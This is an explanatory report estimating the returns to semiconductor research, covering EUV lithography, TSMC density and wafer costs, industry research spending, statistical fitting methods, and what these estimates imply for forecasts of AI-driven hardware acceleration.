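EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the 193-nanometre light used in earlier machines. The first EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but they can print lines 13 nanometres wide, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Chipmakers use them for the finest layers and print the rest with older machines.

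### Why the machine took decades

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice. The tin becomes a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to keep it in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Even a good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

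The source therefore has to be very powerful. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project, describes reaching 250 watts as the main challenge in developing the source. That was enough to print 125 wafers an hour. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita presents the first EUV images in Japan |
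| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships prototypes to two research centres |
| 2010 | Samsung receives a pre-production machine |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-printed chips |

Jos Benschop, who started the programme at ASML, had predicted that volume production would begin in 2006, 13 years before it did. Some of the delay came after the machine worked. Hofman explains that chipmakers had to adapt their masks, coatings and design software, and needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use it.

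ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. That figure leaves out much of the work by chipmakers, suppliers and US government laboratories. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for ASML's research over five years.

The companies did not benefit in proportion to what they had paid. Intel had supported EUV since the 1990s but held off buying the machines because it doubted they were ready. TSMC and Samsung bought them and soon overtook Intel, according to Techzine's *ASML*. This is another reason to measure r for the industry rather than for one company.

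The next generation of machines has a numerical aperture of 0.55 and prints 8-nanometre lines. They cost about $370 million each, and Intel received the first in December 2023, followed by TSMC in late 2024, according to Wikipedia's *ASML Holding*. ASML expects factories to use them for volume production in 2025–2026. TSMC began developing processes for them only in 2025, according to its annual report.

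### Density and efficiency by generation

Chipmakers name their processes after lengths in nanometres, but the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. TSMC's N7, N5, N3 and N2 are its 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre generations, with A16 and A14 to follow. A suffix marks a variant, as in N3E.

The table uses TSMC's advertised improvements. Logic density counts the transistors in circuits that calculate, excluding memory. Operations per joule are for an unchanged speed. The growth rates are continuously compounded, and the dates are approximate.

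| Step | Period | Logic density | Growth per year | Operations per joule | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015–2018 | 3 times | 37% | 2.2 times | 27% |
| N3E to N2P | 2023–2026 | 1.2 times | 6% | 1.6 times | 15% |
| N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 (planned) | Over 1.2 times | 6% | Up to 1.4 times | 12% |

The threefold gain came before EUV, since N7 used only older deep ultraviolet light. TSMC first used EUV in volume production for a variant called N7+. N5 followed with what TSMC calls a substantial improvement in density, so most of the slowdown came after N5. According to 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, N3E came about three years later and was only 1.3 times as dense as N5 on a typical mix of circuits. N2 followed two years after N3E and was 1.15 times as dense.

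EUV did not bring a lasting increase in the pace of shrinking, but it may well have prevented a worse slowdown, because the alternative was to print each layer with even more exposures.

Gains in energy efficiency have slowed much less than gains in density, and for chips limited by power they matter at least as much. But the figures come from TSMC, which sells the processes, and they don't always agree. In *IEDM 2025*, an analysis of TSMC's conference paper on N2, Scotten Jones (2025) measured the bars in a TSMC chart and found that power efficiency improved 55% from N3 to N2. TSMC had announced a 30% saving in power, equivalent to about 43% more operations per joule. The final version of the paper does not include the chart.

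### Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

SRAM is the fast memory that sits on the same chip as the arithmetic units. Its basic cell, which stores one bit, is the same size in TSMC's N2 process as in N5. The first version of N3 had a cell about 5% smaller, according to 3DTested, but N3E went back to the N5 size.

| Process | Cell size (square micrometres) | Density (megabits per square millimetre) | Share of the area that cells fill |
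|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.027 | 25.0 | 68% |
| N5 | 0.021 | 32 | 67% |
| N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 | 67% |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 | 80% |

The N2 figures come from a 2025 conference paper that TSMC's *Memory* summarises. Intel's competing process, 18A, has the same cell size and density (IEEE Spectrum, 2025). The last column is density multiplied by cell size, as Scotten Jones calculates it for N7.

SRAM density rose at N2 although the cell did not shrink. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC reduced the circuitry around the cells. This can't continue for long, because if cells already fill 80% of the area, removing everything else would raise density by only another 25%.

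Memory that shrinks slowly limits how much denser the whole chip can become. TSMC calculates chip density for a mix of 50% logic, 30% memory (SRAM) and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. If logic becomes 20% denser, memory becomes 10% denser and analog circuits stay the same, a chip with that mix becomes only about 12% denser.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

A factory makes many chips on each wafer, so transistors get cheaper only if their density rises faster than the price of the wafer. N2 is about 1.15 times as dense as N3E, so its transistors are cheaper only if an N2 wafer costs less than about 15% more than an N3E wafer.

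TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and reports of them differ widely. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a Commercial Times figure of $30,000 per N2 wafer. PhoneArena reports a rise of only 10–20%, to between $22,000 and $24,000.

| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $22,000 | Falls 4% |
| $20,000 | $24,000 | Rises 4% |
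| $20,000 | $30,000 | Rises 30% |
| $18,000 | $30,000 | Rises 45% |

TechInsights, a firm that models chip costs, concluded from TSMC's accounts that N3 wafers sell in volume for thousands of dollars less than $20,000. Scotten Jones, who works at TechInsights, agrees that $30,000 for an N2 wafer would raise the cost of a transistor dramatically, but he doubts that most customers will pay that much. His estimate is lower, though he gives no figure in the article.

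The newest process may widen the gap. TSMC is considering charging up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. A16 is at most 10% denser than N2P, so a 50% higher price would raise the cost per transistor by at least 36%. A16 is also faster and uses less power, so the cost of a computation would rise by less.

Sources also disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates this to the 28-nanometre generation, over a decade ago. That is hard to reconcile with TSMC's densities, which rose almost fourfold over the steps from N16 to N7 and from N5 to N3E combined, even without counting any gain from N7 to N5. Wafer prices rose a little over threefold in ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*. Logic transistors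 therefore probably kept getting cheaper until N3, though slowly. At N2, the cost per transistor is roughly level if the lower reported prices are right and rises if the higher ones are.

Both sides of this argument use the price that customers pay, which includes TSMC's profit. TSMC's *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026) put shipments at 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024. Dividing the revenue and costs in TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* by these numbers shows that revenue per wafer rose 13% while cost per wafer rose 3.5%. The averages cover both old and new processes, but most of the increase in revenue per wafer came from a higher profit margin. A higher margin would lower an r based on FLOP/$ even if research were as productive as before.

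### Research that pays off late

Most estimates of r divide the growth of output by the growth of research in the same years. This can distort the estimates for a technology like EUV, because the spending is counted during development, before there is any output, and the gains are counted later, once the machines work.

Suppose the true r is 5 and cumulative research grows 6% a year, but for 20 years a fifth of all new research goes into a project that produces no gains until the end. Over those 20 years, the research that has produced gains grows only 5.2% a year, so performance grows 26% a year, and dividing by 6% gives an r of 4.4. The delayed gains then all arrive, so performance grows 45% a year over the next five years, and the same division gives an r of 7.5.

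EUV was a much smaller project than this. ASML spent €6 billion on it over 17 years, an average of about €350 million a year, which is less than 1% of what chip companies spent on research in 2015. If all spending on EUV came to 2% of the total, the two estimates would be 4.9 and 5.2, close to the true value. The distortion would be larger if later shrinks depended on EUV, because EUV's share of the gains would then far exceed its share of the spending.

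Other research also takes years to produce gains. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* describes how companies used the industry's shared roadmap, which ended in 2015, to see what they needed to start working on many years in advance. Ignoring a uniform delay doesn't distort estimates of r while cumulative research grows steadily, because the growth rate is the same whichever years an analyst uses. When growth slows, ignoring the delay makes the estimate too high. If the gains of 2008–2018 came from research done roughly a decade earlier, when cumulative input was growing about 6% a year, Davidson's r for that period falls from 4.3 to 3.8.

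A delay therefore can't explain why performance growth slowed after 2008. A delay should also have made progress in the first years of EUV look better than the research done in those years would have produced, yet density growth slowed.

### Research spending since 2015

None of the estimates of r discussed so far uses actual spending data for the EUV period, because Bloom and colleagues' series ends in the mid-2010s and Davidson extrapolated it from there.

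Market research firms have published more recent totals. They cover chip companies, so ASML and other equipment makers come on top.

- **2015:** $56.4 billion, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016).
- **2017:** $58.9 billion, from IC Insights' *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017* (2018).
- **2020:** $68.4 billion in the first estimate, from IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021).
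- **2021:** about $81 billion. IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) gives $71.4 billion, but also puts the top ten companies' $52.6 billion at 65% of the total, which implies $81 billion. The article's totals seem to carry the wrong years.
- **2023:** about $100 billion, since TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) puts Intel's $16.0 billion at 16% of the total.
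- **2024:** between $103 billion and $117 billion. The 20 largest companies spent $98.7 billion, which Particle.news' *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* puts at 96% of the total. That gives the lower figure. But spending by the top 20 rose 17% that year, and if the whole industry's did too, the total was $117 billion.

TechSpot (2025) reports spending by individual companies in 2024.

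| Company | Research spending, 2024 | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $16.6 billion | +3% |
| NVIDIA | $12.5 billion | +47% |
| Samsung | $9.5 billion | +71% |
| TSMC | $6.4 billion | +9% |

NVIDIA's spending rose another 43% to $18.5 billion in the financial year to January 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). TSMC's rose 21% to NT$246 billion in 2025. It was NT$71 billion in 2016, according to Stock Alarm, so it grew about 14% a year between 2016 and 2025.

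Chinese companies add to the total. Those listed on mainland exchanges spent a record ¥107 billion (about $15 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026). Some of this may duplicate research already done by companies elsewhere, in which case the sum overstates their contribution to progress at the frontier.

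### A rough r for 2015–2025

These figures allow a rough estimate of r for the decade. It is simple arithmetic and not a published result.

The calculation requires the growth rate of cumulative research over 2016–2025. In Davidson's series, cumulative research was growing 5.4% a year around 2015, so the total was about 18.5 times that year's spending (1/0.054). If the industry spent between $110 billion and $135 billion in 2025 and prices rose 3% a year, real spending over 2016–2025 adds up to about 12 times the 2015 figure. The cumulative total would then have grown by a factor of (18.5 + 12)/18.5, or 1.65, which is 5.0% a year.

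Davidson's extrapolation of 5.4% growth was close, even though spending barely kept up with inflation until 2020 and then rose quickly. Cumulative research changes too slowly for a few years of fast growth in spending to matter much. The starting total is a bigger source of uncertainty. Adjusting for salaries would lower the growth rate to about 4%, and counting more of the firms' research would raise it to about 6.5%.

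One measure of output is transistor density at TSMC. The published gains between process generations omit the step from N7 to N5. If density rose between 1.3-fold (about the gain for memory) and twofold in that step, it rose six- to ninefold from 2015 to 2025. The other rows measure output using NVIDIA's chips, whose gains partly reflect new circuit designs.

| Output | Growth per year | r, if research grew 5% a year | r, if research grew 4–6.5% a year |
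|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC transistor density, 2015–2025 | 18–22% | 3.6–4.4 | 2.8–5.5 |
| TSMC transistor density, 2020–2025 | 8% | 1.6 | 1.2–2.0 |
| NVIDIA 32-bit FLOP/$, trend over 2007–2025 | 27% | 5.4 | 4.2–6.8 |
| NVIDIA 16-bit FLOP/$, P100 to Blackwell Ultra, 2016–2025 | 34% | 6.8 | 5.2–8.5 |

Over the whole decade, r was therefore about 4 for density and between 5 and 7 for the price-performance of AI chips. Assuming a ten-year delay between research and results would lower these values by roughly a tenth.

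Profit margins affect the rows for NVIDIA. Its gross margin was 71% in the financial year to January 2026. At a 50% margin, its prices would have been 42% lower and FLOP/$ 1.7 times as high, with no additional research. Spread over a decade, that increase would add about 1.1 to r.

The estimate of 1.6 for the years since 2020 is the most striking and one of the least certain. It is based on five years of data from one company, and density has grown in bursts before. TSMC's progress before 2020 was also partly catching up with Intel, so its later slowdown looks sharper than the slowdown at the frontier.

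Some of the research since 2020 hasn't produced results yet, including the work on A14 and on machines with the larger aperture. But A14 is unlikely to change the overall result much. TSMC promises that A14, which comes three years after N2, will have a little over 20% more logic density. If cumulative research keeps growing 5% a year, that implies an r of only about 1.2.

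## Whether one constant fits the historical record

Cumulative research has grown very little since Dennard scaling ended, which weakens all estimates of r for recent years. At recent growth rates, cumulative research takes about 13 years to double. The table shows the number of doublings in each period, using the growth rates in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Period | Doublings of cumulative research | Doublings of FLOP/$ | r |
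|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 5.47 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 4.66 | 33.4 | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 0.78 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 1.25 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

On Davidson's figures, research input grew by a factor of only 1.7 between 2008 and 2018, so small errors in it have large effects on the recent values of r. These figures give an r of 4.3. If the true factor was 10% higher, r was 3.6, and if it was 10% lower, r was 5.2, the value that Davidson chose for his model. For graphics processors, the same errors give 4.7 and 5.8. For 1970–2008, when research input grew 25-fold, they give 7.0 and 7.4.

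### Growth rates that haven't settled

Some analysts divide the growth of output by the growth of yearly research effort instead of cumulative research. The law of motion shows when this works. Write g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_I for the growth rate of effort. Taking logarithms of the law gives

ln g_A = ln theta - beta × ln A + lambda × ln I

and the change in each term over time is

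d(ln g_A)/dt = lambda × g_I - beta × g_A

If the technology grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so g_A/g_I equals lambda/beta, which is r. If g_A is falling, the left side is negative, and g_A/g_I is larger than r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for AI algorithms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, without assuming that lambda and beta stay constant. They use the ratio of growth rates because algorithms have improved at a fairly steady pace, but chips have not.

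Suppose r is 5, lambda is 1, and effort grows 10% a year for a long time, then its growth suddenly slows to 4% a year. Davidson's series starts and ends with these growth rates, although the slowdown in it was gradual.

| Years since effort slowed | Growth of performance per year | Divided by growth of yearly effort | Divided by growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 12.5 | 5 |
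| 10 | 33.5% | 8.4 | 5 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 6.8 | 5 |
| 30 | 24.4% | 6.1 | 5 |

An analyst who used yearly effort would overestimate r for decades. The estimate would also fall by half over thirty years, so the analyst might conclude that returns were declining even though r stayed at 5.

The adjustment is even slower if lambda is below 1. With lambda at 0.5, the ratio is still 8.4 after twenty years. Slower growth in research spending then explains less of the slowdown in chips, because more of its effect is still to come. In a rough reconstruction of Davidson's series, r falls by 48% after 2008 with lambda at 0.5, compared with 42% with lambda at 1.

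Using cumulative research avoids the problem when lambda is 1, but the analyst has to assume how much research took place before the data begin. The reconstruction starts with a total equal to ten years of spending at the 1970 rate. Changing that assumption mainly affects the earlier value of r.

| Research before 1970, in years of 1970 spending | r, 1970–2008 | r, 2008–2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
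| 5 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 30% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 42% |
| 20 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 53% |

To eliminate the fall, the starting total would have to be as small as about 0.9 years of spending. In the first year, the total would then have more than doubled, and FLOP/$ would have risen nearly thirtyfold. The assumed starting total can therefore change the size of the fall, but it can't plausibly explain all of it.

Erdil and colleagues give a version of the law that needs no starting total:

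A(t2)^beta - A(t1)^beta = beta × theta × (sum of I^lambda between t1 and t2)

The fuller version uses A, the level of the technology, at the first date. The drawback is that theta no longer cancels out, so an analyst needs more readings of A. Erdil and colleagues doubt that the simpler version is often exactly right, because it requires the same law to have held ever since the level of the technology was negligible.

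### Fitting the law to other fields

Erdil and colleagues did not fit the law to chips, but their results for other fields show how much data it needs. They compare several methods:

- **Dividing growth rates** needs only two averages and is good for rough estimates.
- **Linear regression** fits a straight-line relationship between the logarithms in the equation for ln g_A. It fails if the technology ever stands still or gets worse, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm.
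- **Maximum likelihood** adds random noise to the law and finds the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It works best when data are plentiful, but the answer depends on what kind of noise the analyst assumes.
- **Bayesian estimation** starts with a wide range of plausible parameters and narrows it using the data. It can work with a single growth rate, although nobody can then check whether the law itself is right.

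The estimates for US productivity and the chess engine Stockfish use maximum likelihood. The estimates for four other kinds of software are Bayesian, and their ranges are 90% intervals.

| Field | Data on output | r | Uncertainty | Evidence that research input matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 67 yearly values | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if lambda is above zero | Not significant (p = 0.13) |
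| Stockfish | 255 readings | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Computer vision | One growth rate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Too few data to test |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | One growth rate | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Too few data to test |
| Programs for solving logic problems | One growth rate | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Too few data to test |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | One growth rate | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Too few data to test |

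Later estimates for AI software are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields and calls the uncertainty substantial.

The last column concerns the hypothesis that lambda is zero, meaning that research effort has no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues argue that an analyst should be able to reject this hypothesis before using a series of research input for predictions. It can't be rejected with the US productivity series, and they report that such failures are common. When they refitted the law to 100 resampled versions of the productivity data, six of the fits had a negative lambda, which would mean that more research slows progress.

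Lambda and beta are hard to estimate separately because research and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of observations for separating them from n to about n × (1 - ρ²), so the 67 yearly values are equivalent to only about three observations. The ratio r is much easier to estimate, but only under the assumption that research affects productivity.

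Stockfish's developers varied their effort more, so the effect of effort is easier to detect. Even there, the advantage was slight when Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They also had to ensure that the first part included a sudden improvement in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Otherwise the result depended mainly on which version of the law allowed for jumps. NVIDIA's addition of tensor cores could cause a similar problem in chip data.

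Progress can also affect research spending, which can bias estimates of the returns. Stockfish's developers may run more tests when the engine is improving quickly, which would exaggerate the effect of testing. Chip companies might instead spend more because each new generation is harder to develop, and an estimate that ignored this would understate the returns to research.

Chips are probably more like US productivity than like Stockfish, because chip research and performance have both risen for decades with few reversals. Davidson's three readings of FLOP/$ can't show that research mattered, because a law with lambda at zero and beta at 0.09 fits all three exactly. That law implies that FLOP/$ rose more than sixfold in 1970 alone, so yearly data would probably rule it out.

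These results also make it harder to decide which firms' research to count. Ideally, an analyst would choose the research series that best explains the technology's growth. Erdil and colleagues found that often no series explains it significantly better than the assumption that research has no effect.

### Testing for a break

A test for a structural break compares how well one r fits the whole record with how well separate values fit before and after some date. If the separate values improve the fit by much more than random errors probably would, the test rejects a constant r.

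Burg and Ausubel ran a related formal test by comparing growth curves for Intel's chips. Their test relates transistor density to time, not to research, so it can't show whether r changed.

Davidson's three readings of FLOP/$ allow a rough test. The test assumes that the research figures are exact, that lambda is 1, and that each reading has an independent random error. On these assumptions, the fall in r between the two periods is significant at the 5% level only if the typical error (one standard deviation) is less than a factor of 1.7. Errors of that size are quite possible, since two measures of recent progress that Davidson uses diverge by a factor of 1.6 over a decade. These readings are therefore borderline evidence for a break.

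If measurement error were the only problem and the errors were independent, yearly readings would let the test tolerate a typical error of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

The readings between the first and last would help much less if progress itself is partly random, as it is in Erdil and colleagues' models. A lucky discovery raises FLOP/$ permanently, so it affects every later reading. Estimated average growth over 2008–2018 then depends only on the first and last readings. The others show how irregular progress is, but they don't make the estimate more precise.

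In this case, the fall in r is significant only if yearly growth typically differs from its trend by less than about 24 percentage points. That may be true of an average across many chips, but it is doubtful for the single fastest processor, whose speed rises very unevenly.

There are far too few years of data to test whether lambda or beta changed separately. If research and FLOP/$ were as closely correlated as research and productivity are in the US data, ten years of data would give only about as much information as half an observation.

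### What each hypothesis predicts

There are other possibilities besides a constant r, a step down, a one-time fall in theta and a gradual decline. In Davidson's model, r shrinks as chips approach physical limits, but he thinks a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI software. A component that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, so the returns to working on it have to fall. The same should happen with chips as more of their components approach a maximum.

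The table compares the tenfold rise in FLOP/$ between 2008 and 2018 with what each hypothesis predicts from other evidence. The next column gives the version of the hypothesis that matches the tenfold rise, and the last column gives the r that this version implies for 2015–2025. These rough calculations use cumulative research growth of 5.4% a year until 2018 and 5% a year since.

| Hypothesis | Predicted rise in FLOP/$, 2008–2018 | Version that matches the tenfold rise | Implied r, 2015–2025 |
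|---|---|---|---|
| Constant r | 46-fold | None | 7.1 |
| Step down when Dennard scaling ended | 4- to 22-fold | r falls to 4.3 | 4.3 |
| One-time fall in theta | No independent prediction | Theta falls by just under half | 4.9 |
| Gradual decline | 1.3-fold, if r falls as fast as it did for processor speed | r falls 2% a year from 1970 | 3.7 |
| Decline towards a physical limit | Depends on the limit | Limit six to seven orders of magnitude above the 2018 level | 3.9 |

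A constant r of 7.1 fits worst. The 1970–2018 average of 6.7 fits little better, since it predicts a 37-fold rise even though the average includes the slow decade. But a constant r still does better than continuing the earlier trend, which would have given a rise of about 450-fold. Davidson makes this point in favour of the law of motion.

The prediction of a step down comes from the physics of fixed voltage. The tenfold rise is within the predicted range, but this supports the prediction only modestly because the range is wide.

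A gradual decline in r fits the data only if r fell much more slowly for FLOP/$ than for processor speed. If r for FLOP/$ had fallen 9% a year since 1970, as Richard Jones's figures imply for processor speed, it would have been below 1 by 2008. A fall of 2% a year matches the data, taking r from about 10 in 1970 to 4.7 in 2008 and 3.8 in 2018.

In the version with a physical limit, r is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the limit. The fitted limit depends heavily on the last reading. It is less than three orders of magnitude above the 2018 level if FLOP/$ actually rose fivefold between 2008 and 2018, but more than 17 orders of magnitude above it if FLOP/$ rose twentyfold. An estimate of the remaining room for improvement therefore has to come from physics.

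All the hypotheses except a constant r fit the three readings perfectly, but this is not evidence for any of them. A constant r has two adjustable numbers, r and the overall scale, and adding a third makes it possible to match any three readings.

Rough estimates of r for 2015–2025 range from 2.8 to 5.5 for transistor density and from 4.2 to 6.8 for the 32-bit price-performance of NVIDIA's chips. The four hypotheses in which returns changed imply values between 3.7 and 4.9, which are too close together for these estimates to distinguish. An r of 7.1 is above both ranges. It is consistent with the growth in NVIDIA's 16-bit price-performance, but much of that growth came from tensor cores.

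Telling the hypotheses apart will take a long time. If cumulative research keeps growing 5% a year, FLOP/$ would rise between 2018 and 2035 by about 90-fold after a one-time fall in theta, 37-fold after a step down in r, 20-fold with the physical limit, and 15-fold with the gradual decline. Estimates of price-performance can easily differ by a factor of two, so even in 2035 only the highest and lowest projections would be easy to tell apart.

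### Choosing the date of the break

The usual 5% significance threshold is suitable if an analyst chooses the break date before looking at the data. An analyst who first looks for the sharpest change and then tests that date will find false breaks more often. With ten possible dates and independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show a break when r never changed. Tests of neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

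There are many possible dates for a break in returns, from the first slowing of voltage scaling around 1999 to the slower growth of transistor density after 2020. An analyst can also choose among several measures of output, and each adds another chance of finding a break.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of dates tested, so with ten dates, each test has to reach 0.5%. The typical error in Davidson's readings could then be at most a factor of 1.4, down from 1.7, for the result to stay significant. His measures of recent progress differ from each other by more than that.

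The end of Dennard scaling is easier to justify than most dates as the point where returns might have changed, because engineers identified it from leakage and voltage, without using data on prices or research spending. Horowitz and colleagues described the problem in 2005, before most of the slowdown in FLOP/$ had happened. They also gave a reason to expect returns to fall, so an analyst could reasonably test only for a fall. The tolerable error would then be a factor of about 1.9.

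This argument is weaker for Davidson's table, which is split at 2008 because of the available readings, not because of physics. It is also unclear whether physics implies a sharp break in FLOP/$ at any date, because voltage scaling ended over several generations.

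## What the estimates imply when extrapolated into an AI takeoff

The choice between an r of 4.3, 5.2 and 7.1 matters when a forecaster uses r to convert an existing projection of research spending into growth of FLOP/$, because the result is proportional to r. In a model where better chips themselves supply the research, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Its exact value matters much less in that case, as long as it is well above the threshold for speeding up.

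### Forecasts from a given growth in research

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects spending on chip research to grow 17% a year after inflation once governments and companies recognise how valuable advanced AI could be, compared with 4–5% in the years before. The evidence for this figure is loose and includes growth of 15% a year in US defence research from 1950 to 1962, 36% a year in space research from a small base, and 17% a year in ASML's research from 2016 to 2021. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%. The 17% excludes research by AI systems, which his model adds separately.

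If cumulative research grew 17% a year, FLOP/$ would double every 11 months with an r of 4.3, every 9 months with 5.2 and every 7 months with 7.1. Uncertainty about research growth matters more than uncertainty about r. With r at 5.2, Davidson's limits of 8% and 35% annual research growth give doubling times of 20 months and just under 5 months.

Cumulative research would reach 17% growth only gradually, as Davidson stresses. The table shows what happens if cumulative research is growing 5% a year when growth in yearly spending jumps to 17%, with lambda at 1.

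| Years after the jump | Growth of cumulative research | Doubling time of FLOP/$, r = 4.3 | r = 5.2 | r = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 39 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| 5 | 8.4% | 23 months | 19 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 11.8% | 16 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 15.7% | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Over the first ten years, FLOP/$ rises 37-fold with an r of 4.3, 79-fold with 5.2 and 390-fold with 7.1. Ignoring the lag would give a 1,500-fold rise even with the lowest r, which is a larger error than fitting r to the wrong period. If lambda is 0.5, each step in the table takes twice as long.

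Davidson worries that his model may make this lag too long, because spending in it can grow faster but can't jump. If yearly spending suddenly doubled, the growth rate of cumulative research would immediately double from 5% to 10%.

### When better chips supply the research

Now suppose AI systems do some of the research and run on the chips they help to improve. Let a be the share of research input that hardware supplies, in the sense that a 1% improvement in hardware raises research effort by a%. If the number of chips and all other inputs stay the same, research effort is

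I = constant × A^a

Substituting this into the law of motion gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(-beta) × A^(lambda × a)

Since r is lambda/beta, beta equals lambda/r, and the equation becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(lambda × (a - 1/r))

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires r to be above 1/a. This threshold is the usual 1 if hardware supplies all the research input, but 2 if it supplies half. Lambda affects how quickly growth changes, but not the threshold.

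Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for technologies that help improve themselves. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in the technology raises the absolute amount of progress per year by more than 1%, with outside inputs unchanged. For the chip loop, the increase is (1 + lambda × a - beta)%, so their condition gives the same threshold.

The table shows how much each doubling of hardware performance multiplies the growth rate, with lambda at 1.

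| Share of input from hardware (a) | Threshold for r | r = 4.3 | r = 5.2 | r = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The 0.7 figure comes from Davidson, who assumes that physical equipment makes up 30% of the input to chip research and that AI can take over only the other 70%, which is cognitive work. A share of 0.35 then means that AI does half of the cognitive tasks.

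If hardware supplies everything, the choice of period hardly affects the acceleration. Ten doublings take 2.4 times as long as the first with an r of 4.3, and 2.2 times as long with an r of 7.1. If hardware's share is 0.35, they take 7.1 times as long with the lower r and 5.7 times as long with the higher one. If its share is 0.2, growth slows down with an r of 4.3 but speeds up with an r of 7.1.

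These comparisons start both loops at the same speed. In practice, a higher r also makes the first doubling faster, because initial growth is r times the growth of cumulative research.

Lambda has a larger effect than the choice of period. If lambda is 0.4, the value that Erdil and colleagues' data on the chess engine Stockfish suggest, the factors in the top row fall from 1.70–1.81 to 1.24–1.27. But the chip record gives far less information about lambda than about r.

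### How much automation acceleration needs

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, derive a threshold for several feedback loops at once. With their central estimates, growth becomes explosive if

0.5 × f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_h > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI takes over from people: f_A in general research, f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research and f_h in chip research. The 5 is the value of r for chips from Bloom and colleagues.

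If AI automates only chip research, it has to take over more than 20% of the tasks before chip progress starts to accelerate. The threshold is 23% with an r of 4.3 and 14% with an r of 7.1. This model doesn't treat laboratory equipment as a separate input to research, and adding Davidson's 30% share for equipment raises the thresholds to 33% and 20%. The period an analyst chooses therefore affects how early in automation the acceleration starts.

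Hardware matters less if AI automates software research first. Fully automating software research would by itself bring the sum to the threshold of 1, so even a little automation of chip research would push the sum above it.

These percentages depend on AI's work combining smoothly with the other inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of people, experiments or data can make additional AI work less useful. In the chip loop, such a shortage would lower *a* as hardware improved. If *a* fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 1.4 to 5. A loop with a constant *r* of 4.3 would then speed up at first and slow down later.

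### The range of r in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* allows a far wider range of r than the historical estimates do. It divides a lambda of 0.4 by Davidson's r of 5.2 to get 0.077 for its phi, which corresponds to beta, and then lets phi vary by roughly a factor of ten in either direction. With lambda at 0.4, r can therefore range from about 0.5 to 52. The low end is below the threshold even if hardware supplies all the research input, and the high end is far above it.

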